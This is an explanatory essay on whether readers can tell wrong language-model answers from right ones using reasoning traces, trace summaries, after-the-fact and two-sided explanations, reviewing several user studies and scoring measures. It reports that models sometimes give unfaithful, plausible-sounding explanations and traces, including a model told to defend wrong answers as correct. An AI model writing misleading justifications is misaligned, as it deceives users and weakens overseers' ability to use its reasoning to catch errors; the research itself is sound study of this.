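# Can a reader detect a wrong answer from a language model's explanation?

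## What an explanation should do for a reader when the answer is wrong

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons with their answers, for example when a user asks for a sum, a diagnosis or a piece of code. An explanation, in the broad sense, is any text offered in support of an answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer.

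People use explanations to decide whether to believe a model, often when they cannot check the answer itself. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes users who must judge the answer themselves, with the explanation as an aid, because the model comes with no guarantee of correctness. A clumsy explanation of a right answer wastes a little of the reader's time, but when the answer is wrong, the explanation may be the reader's only chance of finding out. It can also do harm by making the wrong answer look well founded or by teaching the reader something false.

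### Who writes the explanation, and when

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked solutions before a question and found that large models then wrote out their own steps and solved many more word problems. They hoped people could use the steps to find where the reasoning had gone wrong, but left open how well the steps reflected the model's underlying computation. Newer "reasoning models" such as DeepSeek R1 routinely write a trace, which can be long. In one case from *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of a tool for diagnosing faulty traces, a reader searched a 97-step trace and found that the cause of the error was an early mistake in borrowing from one digit to the next.

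Users of the big commercial models see at most a summary of the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says the displayed text is "never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes the summary, and with the newer Claude models developers get it only if they ask. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement, and Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts". Readers can see the full trace mainly with models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek R1 and the gpt-oss models covered in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

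A summary can leave out the steps where a mistake would be. Palod and colleagues give the example of a problem about the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1's trace shows two integrations by parts line by line. The summary, written by the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, replaces them with "After performing the necessary calculations" and gives the result. The result is right, but a reader could not tell that from the summary.

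An after-the-fact explanation is written to justify an answer that has already been given. The model that gave the answer may write it, when a user asks "why?", or another model may. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, R1 answered the questions and a separate model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications. The researchers gave V3 each question and R1's answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

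A two-sided explanation gives reasons for and against the model's answer. V3 wrote these too, again after the fact, with up to 250 words for each side. The case against can be rather hypothetical. For the integral above, which R1 got right, V3 wrote that the answer would change if the integral of x sin x from 0 to π/2 were −1 instead of its actual value, 1. V3 had listed possible mistakes, none of which R1 had made.

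An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer. It is plausible if it seems right to the reader, whether or not it is right or faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on separating the two and warned that people who rate explanations can rate only plausibility, since they cannot see the model's workings. Researchers cannot see them directly either, so they rely on indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

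Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to find. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) reports that models gave misleading accounts of the evidence that had influenced their answers to some medical questions. Palod and colleagues asked participants after each problem whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of V3's one-sided justifications and only 56.5% of R1's traces, even though V3 had no part in reaching those answers and R1 had at least written its traces while reaching them. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) partly blames training, which it says pushes models towards convincing explanations.

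### Three tests and one wrong sum

When the answer is wrong, there are three things to ask about the explanation.

1. Does it expose the error, so that an attentive reader can see that the answer is wrong?
2. Can the reader work out the right answer from it?
3. Does it add errors of its own, meaning false statements or mistaken concepts that the reader would not have met without it?

A small published example can test all of them. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, examined 200 outputs from GPT-4 and found hardly any misleading explanations. They suspected that the questions were too easy, since a language model had written them and probably stayed close to familiar material. So they made up a sum with less common numbers, 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54, and gave it to a model, which answered 0.8117. When asked to explain, the model said to add the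 two fractions and then add 0.54. It said that the fractions come to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 gives 0.8117.

The explanation exposes the error. 0.7117 plus 0.54 is 1.2517, so the last step contradicts the answer of 0.8117, and a reader can see this without working with fractions. A reader with some feel for fractions can also notice that 1/7 is less than 0.15 and 1/17 is less than 0.06, so their sum cannot be close to 0.7. A reader given only the answer would have to do the whole sum to reject it, because 0.8117 looks reasonable.

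A reader can also recover the right answer, because the explanation's method is sound. Following it with a calculator gives about 0.2017 for the fractions and about 0.7417 for the whole. But this is an easy case. The question already shows what to add, so the explanation deserves little credit. In a physics problem, where choosing the method is most of the work, a correct method with an arithmetic error would be much more useful.

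The explanation adds two errors. The fractions do not sum to 0.7117, and 0.7117 plus 0.54 is not 0.8117. Someone who read only the answer would see one false statement, while someone who also read the explanation would see three. All three are arithmetic slips, and none would mislead a reader about how to add fractions.

Conceptual errors are a different matter. Kunz and Kuhlmann imagine a person who says that 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 is 11, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 1 + 10 = 11. The right answer is 5.5. A reader who does not know that multiplication comes before addition may find this convincing and take the wrong order of operations along to the next sum. (The imagined person also turns the × into a +, since working from left to right would give 10.)

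The error in the fraction example is unusually easy to find. Suppose the explanation gave 0.2717 instead of 0.7117 as the sum of the fractions, then added 0.54 to get 0.8117. The final addition would be correct, and a rough estimate would no longer help much, because 0.2717 is about the right size. To catch the mistake, the reader would have to work out 1/7 + 1/17 to two decimal places, and a reader who is going to do that hardly needs the explanation. The method and the wrong answer are unchanged, and the altered version adds one false statement where the original added two, so by that count it is the better explanation. It is worse only because it lacks the contradiction that gave the reader a quick way to find the error.

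An explanation can even leave out the intermediate number: "Add the two fractions, then add 0.54, and the result is 0.8117." Everything in this version is true except the answer, and a reader can still find the right answer by doing the arithmetic. But a reader who doesn't do the arithmetic has no error to notice. The summary of R1's integral has this form.

### The argument for trusting a sound-looking explanation

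A reader who checks an explanation, finds nothing wrong and believes the answer is relying on an argument, usually without spelling it out. It goes roughly like this:

1. Explanations of wrong answers contain flaws that explanations of right answers lack.
2. Readers notice those flaws.
3. A flaw that a reader has noticed is good evidence that the answer is wrong.

Conclusion: a sound-looking explanation is a reason to trust the answer.

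Strictly speaking, an explanation can help a reader detect wrong answers without being faithful, as long as how it looks is linked to whether the answer is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg give a thought experiment in which a system "explains" its outputs by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when the output is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides, but users would do better with them, because the nicer-looking explanations go with the right outputs.

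In mathematics, a complete derivation of a wrong answer must contain a mistake, because valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false result. Wei and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning that LaMDA, a Google model of the time, gave for school-level word problems. Of 50 chains of reasoning that ended in the right answer, 48 were sound and 2 reached it by coincidence. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, with a small flaw such as a calculation error or one missing step, and the other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. These results clearly support the expectation that explanations of wrong answers contain flaws, though they come from an old model and an easy kind of problem.

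Outside mathematics, there is less reason to expect the explanation of a wrong answer to contain a mistake, because explanations are seldom complete derivations. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that GPT-4's explanations often listed only some of the contributing factors, as human explanations do. An explanation that leaves out factors can support a false conclusion even if every statement in it is true.

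Readers may not notice the flaws, though the evidence here is only one case, another example from the same paper. GPT-4 had to write a search pattern for words with three consonants and one vowel. Its pattern finds only words in which the vowel comes last, but its explanation lists "milk", "help" and "desk" as matches. None of them ends in a vowel, so the explanation contradicts itself, much as the fraction explanation does. Only one of three raters noticed, even though all three were answering a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the explanation was misleading. The other two agreed as soon as they heard about the contradiction.

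Noticing a flaw can also mislead a reader. The two lucky chains of thought in Wei and colleagues' sample had real flaws but reached the right answers by chance. Some apparent flaws are not real. R1's trace for the integral includes a question about whether the rule it has just used is always valid, and then correctly derives the rule again. An anxious reader might take the question as a sign of an error.

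Rough arithmetic shows that the conclusion depends most on the premise that readers notice flaws. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. Suppose also, following Wei and colleagues' sample, that all 100 wrong answers have flawed explanations and so do 4% of the right ones, or 36. A reader who notices every flaw and never imagines one will flag 136 answers. About 74% of those are wrong, and every answer that passes is right. If the reader notices only one flaw in three, they will flag about 45 answers, and about 74% of those will still be wrong. But about 67 of the roughly 955 answers that pass will also be wrong, or 7%, compared with 10% if the reader had believed every answer.

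A reader who misses most flaws can therefore still learn a lot from finding one, but learns very little from finding none. The numbers are illustrative, but this asymmetry does not depend much on them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reaches a similar view by studying faithfulness. It documents rare cases in which traces gave a misleading account of how the model reached its answer to naturally worded questions. These cases support using traces to flag unreliable answers, but being much more cautious about treating a trace as proof that an answer is correct.

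## How to measure whether readers tell wrong answers from right ones

The argument for trusting an explanation that looks sound depends mostly on whether readers notice flaws. To test this, experimenters need readers, answers they already know to be right or wrong, and a way to score the readers' responses. Scoring needs care because a reader can get full marks on several common measures without learning anything from the explanation.

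### Trust ratings and error counts

The easiest method, and a common one, is to ask people to rate, say from 1 to 7, how much they trust a system or how useful they found an explanation. But a high rating is desirable only if the system is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who took advice from AI systems and concluded that such ratings do not show whether people relied on the advice appropriately. A person can trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. The review uses a stricter definition from earlier research, under which people rely on advice appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

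Asking people which explanations they prefer has the same weakness. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in explanations with six formats. The format that readers most often chose as best for locating errors also produced the most false alarms.

A reader can catch every wrong answer by rejecting all answers without reading any explanations, so counting the wrong answers caught doesn't show whether readers can tell wrong answers from right ones. Counting how often people agree with the system, as eight of the 22 experiments did, is no better because it ignores whether the system was right.

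A reader can know exactly how unreliable a model is and still be unable to spot its mistakes. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and a reader who knows this decides whether to accept each one by tossing a coin. The reader will accept the correct proportion of answers, but will accept wrong answers as often as right ones. Knowing the average error rate is called calibration, and knowing which answers are wrong is called discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that estimate their own confidence.

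### Five measures

A useful score needs at least two rates, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The other measures follow from these.

- **Acceptance of right answers (R)** is the share of right answers that the reader judges to be right. The remainder are false alarms.
- **Acceptance of wrong answers (W)** is the share of wrong answers that the reader judges to be right. The remainder are detected errors.
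- **Discrimination** is R − W, in percentage points. It is zero for a reader who accepts everything, for one who rejects everything, and on average for one who tosses a coin.
- **The acceptance ratio** is R/W. It is the factor by which the reader's acceptance should move the odds that the answer is right.
- **False trust** is the share of accepted answers that are in fact wrong.

Suppose a reader accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Discrimination is 40 percentage points and the acceptance ratio is 2. If the model is right three times out of four, the odds that an answer is right are 3 to 1, and they rise to 6 to 1 for answers this reader accepts. False trust is therefore one in seven, or about 14%, compared with 25% for someone who accepts every answer.

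Discrimination and the acceptance ratio can rank readers differently. A reader who accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 20 points, and so does one who accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. But the ratio is about 1.3 for the lenient reader and 3 for the strict one. The strict reader's acceptance is much stronger evidence that an answer is right, but that reader also rejects 70% of the right answers.

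Psychologists have a standard way to separate strictness from the ability to discriminate, called signal detection theory. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive advice from AI systems. The standard formulas are

d′ = z(R) − z(W)

c = −½ [z(R) + z(W)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means a general readiness to accept advice, whatever its quality, and a positive c a general reluctance.

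Berger and colleagues collected ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and misleading headlines. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgment, people switched to the AI's view 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The 14-point difference means they did distinguish right advice from wrong, but not by much. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 conditions in which the AI explained its advice, and these showed no clear overall gain in d′. This is discouraging, but it may not apply to language models. In the hotel-review study, for example, the explanations were highlighted words, heatmaps and example reviews, none of which gives the reader an argument to check.

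Some researchers ask readers for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no. They can then compute the AUC, which is the probability that a reader gives more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means it is perfect. Steyvers and colleagues used the AUC to score people's confidence in model answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers chose the type of explanation to fit the model's confidence in its answer.

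In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people give their own answer before they see the advice. Researchers can then distinguish people who changed their minds from people who already agreed. This design is good if people can produce an answer, but it is of little use for the readers who most need the explanation, those who have no idea how to solve the problem.

### An experiment with readers who cannot check the answer

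Palod and colleagues designed their experiment for this kind of reader. They took physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from JEE-Bench, a collection based on the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates recruited through the online platform Prolific, and most of them could not solve the problems.

Each participant worked through eight problems, which the researchers had chosen so that R1 had four right and four wrong. For each problem, the participant first said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. Anyone who claimed to know the answer had to give it. Then the participant saw R1's answer and judged whether it was correct.

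Participants received $3.00 for taking part, plus a bonus of $0.25 for each correct judgment, up to $2.00. The bonus gave them a reason to think about doubtful answers rather than click "yes" all eight times, which would have been the easiest way to earn a flat fee.

The study had five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four saw the answer and one of R1's trace, a summary of the trace, an after-the-fact explanation or a two-sided explanation. Nobody saw more than one kind of explanation, so participants could not compare them, but differences between the groups may partly reflect differences between the people in them.

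| What the reader saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Acceptance ratio | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 1.11 | 47% |
| After-the-fact explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 1.28 | 44% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 1.44 | 41% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 1.29 | 44% |
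| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 1.39 | 42% |

Palod and colleagues report the acceptance rates, and the other columns follow from them by arithmetic.

Even the readers of traces and two-sided explanations judged only about 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. With yes-or-no judgments, a discrimination of 21 points amounts to an AUC of about 0.60. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* puts the AUC of models' own confidence signals at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The tasks differ, so this comparison is loose, but readers with an explanation don't seem to be good at detecting errors.

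### Are traces "persuasive but not informative"?

Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast between types of explanation than their figures support. They conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that people who read them accept more answers, right or wrong. They also conclude that only the two-sided explanation "genuinely improves" readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

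Readers accepted right answers almost 15 points more often with the trace than with the answer alone, but accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate (54.0% against 54.2%). If the trace only persuaded, they would have accepted more of both. Discrimination with the trace was 21 points, the same as with the two-sided explanation. After-the-fact explanations looked slightly more like mere persuasion, because readers accepted wrong answers about 4 points more often than with the answer alone. But they accepted right answers about 14 points more often, so they also discriminated better.

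Signal detection analysis gives the same ranking. Its d′ statistic measures how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Calculated from the published rates, d′ is about 0.16 for the bare answer, 0.39 for the summary, 0.44 for the after-the-fact explanation, 0.54 for the two-sided explanation and 0.57 for the trace. The criterion c, which is lower when readers are more willing to accept an answer, is about −0.4 for the trace and the after-the-fact explanation and about −0.2 for the other three. Taken at face value, these figures mean that traces make readers both more willing to accept an answer and better at judging whether it is right.

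Compared with people who saw only the answer, readers of the summary accepted more right answers (66.0% against 60.4%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0% against 54.2%). This contradicts Palod and colleagues' claim that only the two-sided explanation improved both. Readers of the trace also did better on both, though their 0.2-point difference on wrong answers is too small to be meaningful.

The trace helped readers recognize right answers but did not help them catch more errors. Its readers detected 46.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 45.8% for readers of the bare answer, but their false alarm rate was 25% instead of about 40%. Readers of the two-sided explanation detected 53.1% of the wrong answers, with a false alarm rate of 32%. If a missed error does serious harm and a false alarm does little, the two-sided explanation is preferable to the trace on these numbers.

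But this depends partly on how strict the readers were, and readers can become stricter without learning anything new. Suppose the trace readers had rejected, at random, one in five of the answers they accepted. They would then have accepted about 60% of the right answers, the same as readers of the bare answer, but only about 43% of the wrong ones, 11 points fewer than those readers. A text that only made readers more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, could not produce this advantage.

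### How much of this could be chance?

With so few people, none of these comparisons is secure. Each group made about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. (The percentages fit exactly 100 in three groups and 96 in the other two, as if two of the groups had 24 people.) If every judgment were independent, the standard error of discrimination would be

√[R(1 − R)/n + W(1 − W)/n]

which is about 7 points in each group. A 95% interval therefore extends about 13 or 14 points in each direction. Discrimination could plausibly lie anywhere from about 8 to 34 points for the trace, from 7 to 35 for the two-sided explanation, and from −8 to 20 for the bare answer.

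So readers of the trace and of the two-sided explanation could probably tell wrong answers from right ones to some extent, while readers of the bare answer may not have been able to at all. It is much less certain that either explanation works better than the bare answer. The gap is about 15 points, but the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 10, so the interval runs from roughly −5 to 34. The estimated gap between the trace and the two-sided explanation is practically zero, with an uncertainty of almost 20 points either way. The experiment cannot show that they are equally good, and certainly not that one works and the other does not.

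The judgments are not independent either, because each person made eight of them. Some people say yes to almost everything, and having a few more of them in one group would raise its acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The formula therefore understates the uncertainty in each acceptance rate. Discrimination is affected less, because subtracting W from R largely removes the effect of a habit of saying yes. But people also differ in how well they discriminate, and the subtraction does not remove those differences.

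The choice of problems may matter even more. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, so about half of each group's judgments of wrong answers concern the same two answers and the same two explanations. If one of those explanations contained an obvious muddle, and acceptance of that answer fell by 40 points, the whole group's acceptance of wrong answers would fall by about 10 points. A repeat of the experiment would need many more wrong answers, each with its own explanation, because recruiting more people would not reduce this effect.

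### Readers who know the answer and readers who don't

Palod and colleagues also split the judgments by how familiar participants said they were with the problem. People who said they knew the answer immediately judged R1's answer correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw nothing else. They were right 79.2% of the time with the summary and 76.9% with the after-the-fact explanation, but only 63.6% with the trace and 61.5% with the two-sided explanation. People who can compare R1's answer with their own presumably don't need an explanation. Few participants knew the answers, so it's hard to say whether a long trace or a list of objections confuses these people.

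Participants who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with the two-sided explanation. They judged 64.0% of the answers correctly, and 35.7% of the answers they accepted were wrong. With the bare answer, the figures were 47.4% and 51.0%. The summary helped these readers only slightly, with figures of 51.8% and 44.9%, and Palod and colleagues identify it as the worst of the explanations for this group.

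For readers who could not solve the problem at all, the results were as follows.

| What the reader saw | Judgments correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46.7% | 54.3% |
| After-the-fact explanation | 51.2% | 53.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 56.7% | 45.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 57.0% | 48.1% |
| Full trace | 58.9% | 43.9% |

Palod and colleagues recommend the two-sided explanation for these readers too, noting that it produced less false trust than the summary. But the trace did better than both on each measure, though its leads are too small to justify recommending traces. Still, the researchers designed the experiment for these readers, and the results give no reason to think that traces serve them worse than two-sided explanations do.

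The after-the-fact explanation helped readers little. False trust was 53.6%, almost the same as with the answer alone. This is the experiment's strongest evidence for the "persuasive but not informative" verdict, and it applies to an explanation written by another model that was told to defend the answer.

### When readers find the explanation helpful

Palod and colleagues also compared the judgments with participants' helpfulness ratings. When participants rated a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they rated it unhelpful, they had accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct.

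The trace's overall discrimination was 21 points, but approximate counts reconstructed from the published percentages show that it varied with whether readers found the trace helpful. When they did, they accepted about 55 of 62 right answers (89%) and 43 of 51 wrong ones (84%), so discrimination was about 4 points. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted about 20 of 38 right answers (53%) and 11 of 49 wrong ones (22%), so discrimination was about 30 points.

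Two-sided explanations show the reverse pattern. When readers found these explanations helpful, they accepted about 73% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. When readers did not find them helpful, they accepted about half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones.

Readers who felt they understood how R1 had reached its answers believed nearly all of them, so "persuasive but not informative" is a fair description of the traces that readers found helpful. The useful information seems to have come from traces that put readers off. These accompanied wrong answers somewhat more often than right ones, and readers were also fairly good at deciding which of those answers to reject.

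However, participants rated the explanation after they had judged the answer. Someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong has a reason to say that the reasoning behind it did not help. This could explain some of the difference between traces rated helpful and those rated unhelpful, even if helpfulness did not affect anyone's judgment. Palod and colleagues warn against taking the better results with unhelpful traces as a sign that those traces were better explanations.

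Whether readers find an explanation helpful is a poor guide to whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers rated after-the-fact explanations helpful most often and traces least often, yet those who read traces were at least as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### False trust with a more accurate model

A false trust of over 40% sounds alarming. Most of it, however, comes from the researchers' decision to make half of the answers wrong. Even a reader who accepted every answer would have had a false trust of only 50%. If a share p of the model's answers is right, then

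false trust = (1 − p)W / [pR + (1 − p)W]

If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who believes every answer has a false trust of 10%. With the experiment's acceptance rates, the formula gives about 9% for the bare answer, 8% for the after-the-fact explanation and the summary, and 7% for the trace and the two-sided explanation. The difference between the best explanation and no explanation shrinks from about 6 points to about 2.

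The readers, R and W all stay the same in this calculation, so false trust can be compared across experiments only if the models were equally accurate. The acceptance ratio is better for such comparisons. For the trace, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.4. The odds rise from 1:1 to 1.4:1 for a model that is right half the time, and from 9:1 to about 12.5:1 for one that is right 90% of the time.

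Greater accuracy also affects whether readers' judgment is more reliable than accepting every answer. With a model that is right 90% of the time, readers would judge about 72% of answers correctly if they saw the trace, 66% if they saw two-sided explanations, and 59% if they saw only the answer. A reader who accepted every answer would be correct 90% of the time. Berger and colleagues describe a similar case in one of their datasets, where an AI spotted deceptive hotel reviews with 87% accuracy and people on their own managed 51%. People would have done better by taking more of the AI's advice.

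The reader's doubts can still be useful, because a reader who rejects an answer can look the matter up or ask someone instead of believing the opposite. On the same assumptions, trace readers would reject 27% of the 90%-accurate model's answers, including 46% of its errors. Readers of the bare answer would catch the same share of errors but would have to check 40% of the answers, which is hardly better than checking answers at random. Readers of two-sided explanations would check 34% of the answers and catch 53% of the errors.

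All of this assumes that R and W would stay the same with a better model, and they probably wouldn't. People who learn that a model is usually right are likely to accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones. The mistakes a better model still makes may also be harder to spot. Both effects would raise W, so the estimate of about 7% false trust for trace readers is probably too low.

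## Why readers accept wrong answers that come with explanations

In the exam-problem experiment, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, whatever text came with them. Most participants could not solve the problems, so they had little basis for judging the answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), participants accepted about three quarters of the wrong answers, even though the questions were everyday factual ones with explanations anyone can follow, such as a comparison of the populations of two places.

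### The same questions with right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues wrote 32 two-choice questions based on children's books of surprising facts. They kept the 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. One asks whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. (The real share is about half.)

For each question, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain in one paragraph why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. The explanations were therefore written after the fact, but the researchers say they resembled what ChatGPT wrote when asked only the question. They attributed the answers to an invented assistant called Theta and showed them to 308 adults in the United States.

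Each participant answered eight questions with help from Theta, which was right on four and wrong on four. Half of its answers included an explanation and half included three links to sources, in every combination. Participants could open the links but could not search the web themselves, and nobody told them whether Theta had been right.

| What the reader saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
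|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 points |

Without sources, an explanation raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when Theta was right and lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% when Theta was wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer got the question right, and the drop means that fewer people rejected Theta's wrong answers when they came with an explanation.

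Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because of the questions chosen. Most people in the pilot study had guessed wrong on them, so the wrong answers presumably seemed more likely from the start.

Explanations may have helped a little without sources, where discrimination rose by about 6 points, but with sources it fell by about 2 points. Averaged over both cases, an explanation raised the acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7, which is very close to pure persuasion. The 4.6-point rise for wrong answers without sources could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 3 points, but the average rise of 7 points probably isn't.

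Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. When responses had no sources, the average was 5.52 for explanations of right answers and 5.51 for explanations of wrong ones. If the explanations of wrong answers had flaws, participants did not, on average, rate them lower for it.

Explanations also made people less curious. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask. With an explanation, only 28% did. People with no further questions are unlikely to find out that they have been misled.

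Asking follow-up questions might not have helped much, though. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions using the real ChatGPT, which they could question for as long as they liked. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. They then answered the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

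### Contradictions in plain sight

Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradict themselves, while none of the 12 explanations of right answers do. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gives populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another describes skin as containing a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gives 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third calls the platypus the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, then mentions echidnas as another.

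Readers were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when the explanation was consistent (83.3%). Nineteen participants later wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself, and one of them had worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50%.

Still, about 70% acceptance is high. The explanations were under 180 words and required no special knowledge, and Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions. Someone who knew nothing about the subjects but rejected every self-contradicting explanation would have accepted all of the right answers and three quarters of the wrong ones. That 25-point discrimination is far better than participants achieved under any condition.

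The comparison between consistent and inconsistent explanations is weaker than the rest of the experiment. The researchers did not insert the contradictions, so the two kinds of explanation belong to different questions. One group has only three questions, so some of the 14-point gap may come from how believable those particular wrong answers were. Nobody tested how a contradiction affects readers when the answer is right.

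The other nine explanations of wrong answers had no such contradiction. To catch those errors, a reader needed to know something about the subject or look it up.

### Evidence from outside the model

Unlike explanations, links to sources helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. When Theta gave only its answer, adding links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. When Theta also gave an explanation, adding links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 points and raised acceptance of right ones by about 2.

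The links were real and relevant, and the pages mostly contained accurate information, so a reader who opened them could often find the right answer. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People rejected 37% of the wrong answers when they opened a link and 24% when they did not. Opening a link may not have caused all of this difference, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it.

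An older experiment suggests why outside evidence helps and where it fails. In 2020, question-answering systems typically picked a short answer out of a collection of documents and could show the passage it came from. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested such a system on over 500 people. Each person judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

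The explanations helped people judge the answers. People who heard only the answer judged 57.2% of answers correctly. This rose to 68.1% when they also heard the system's confidence, and to 77.6% for people who instead read the answer, the confidence and a paragraph from Wikipedia. People who read the paragraph accepted 30% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% for people who heard only the answer and the confidence.

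González and colleagues then looked at the mistakes people still made. Between 60% and 65% involved a passage that sounded plausible but did not answer the question. For example, the system answered that Saint Anthony of Padua is the patron saint of adoptive parents. Its evidence was a sentence that gave his birth name and described him as a Portuguese priest and Franciscan friar. The sentence could be entirely true, but it has nothing to do with adoptive parents.

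Another 30% to 35% of the mistakes came from words that the question and the passage shared. For example, the system answered 30 when asked how many teams are in baseball's National League. The passage said that 30 teams play in the National League and American League, with 15 in each, but many readers seem to have stopped at the phrase that matched the question.

A reader can catch both errors by asking whether the passage supports the answer. This works because Wikipedia's editors were not trying to defend the system's answer, so when the answer was wrong, the support was often visibly missing. A language model that has to justify the same answer can write the missing support. It might write that Saint Anthony became the patron of adoptive parents because he cared for orphans, and the reader would then have no gap to notice.

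This could explain why the Wikipedia passages helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones while ChatGPT's explanations did not. But the experiments also differ in other ways. González and colleagues paid people to be careful. They also removed questions where the system was right but the passage failed to show it, which made the passages look more useful than they would be in practice.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims using explanations from language models, search results or both. The models were from 2023 or earlier. Readers of explanations were about as accurate as people using search results, and faster, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong.

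The researchers then tried two-sided explanations. These reduced the over-reliance, which is consistent with the exam-problem experiment, but the readers who saw them still did not do significantly better than people who used search results. A two-sided explanation gives the case against the claim as well as the case for it, but the reader still has to decide which of two fluent cases is right.

Si and colleagues found that giving people both search results and an explanation brought no benefit over search results alone, though with only 16 people in each group they could have missed a moderate benefit. The result is surprising if readers check the explanation against the search results. Perhaps people who have read an explanation see little reason to go through the evidence. In the Theta experiment, people opened links slightly less often when they also had an explanation, but this difference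 may be due to chance.

### Length, formal structure and references

If readers cannot check an explanation's content, they may judge it by how it looks. Length is the best-documented example. Steyvers and colleagues report in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. They also found that people who read the model's default explanations tended to overestimate how often it was right.

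The length of an explanation can be informative, because a longer passage can hold more evidence. The readers in the 2020 experiment did slightly better with a whole paragraph from Wikipedia than with one sentence, though the difference was not statistically significant. Length becomes a less reliable signal when a model can add text without adding evidence.

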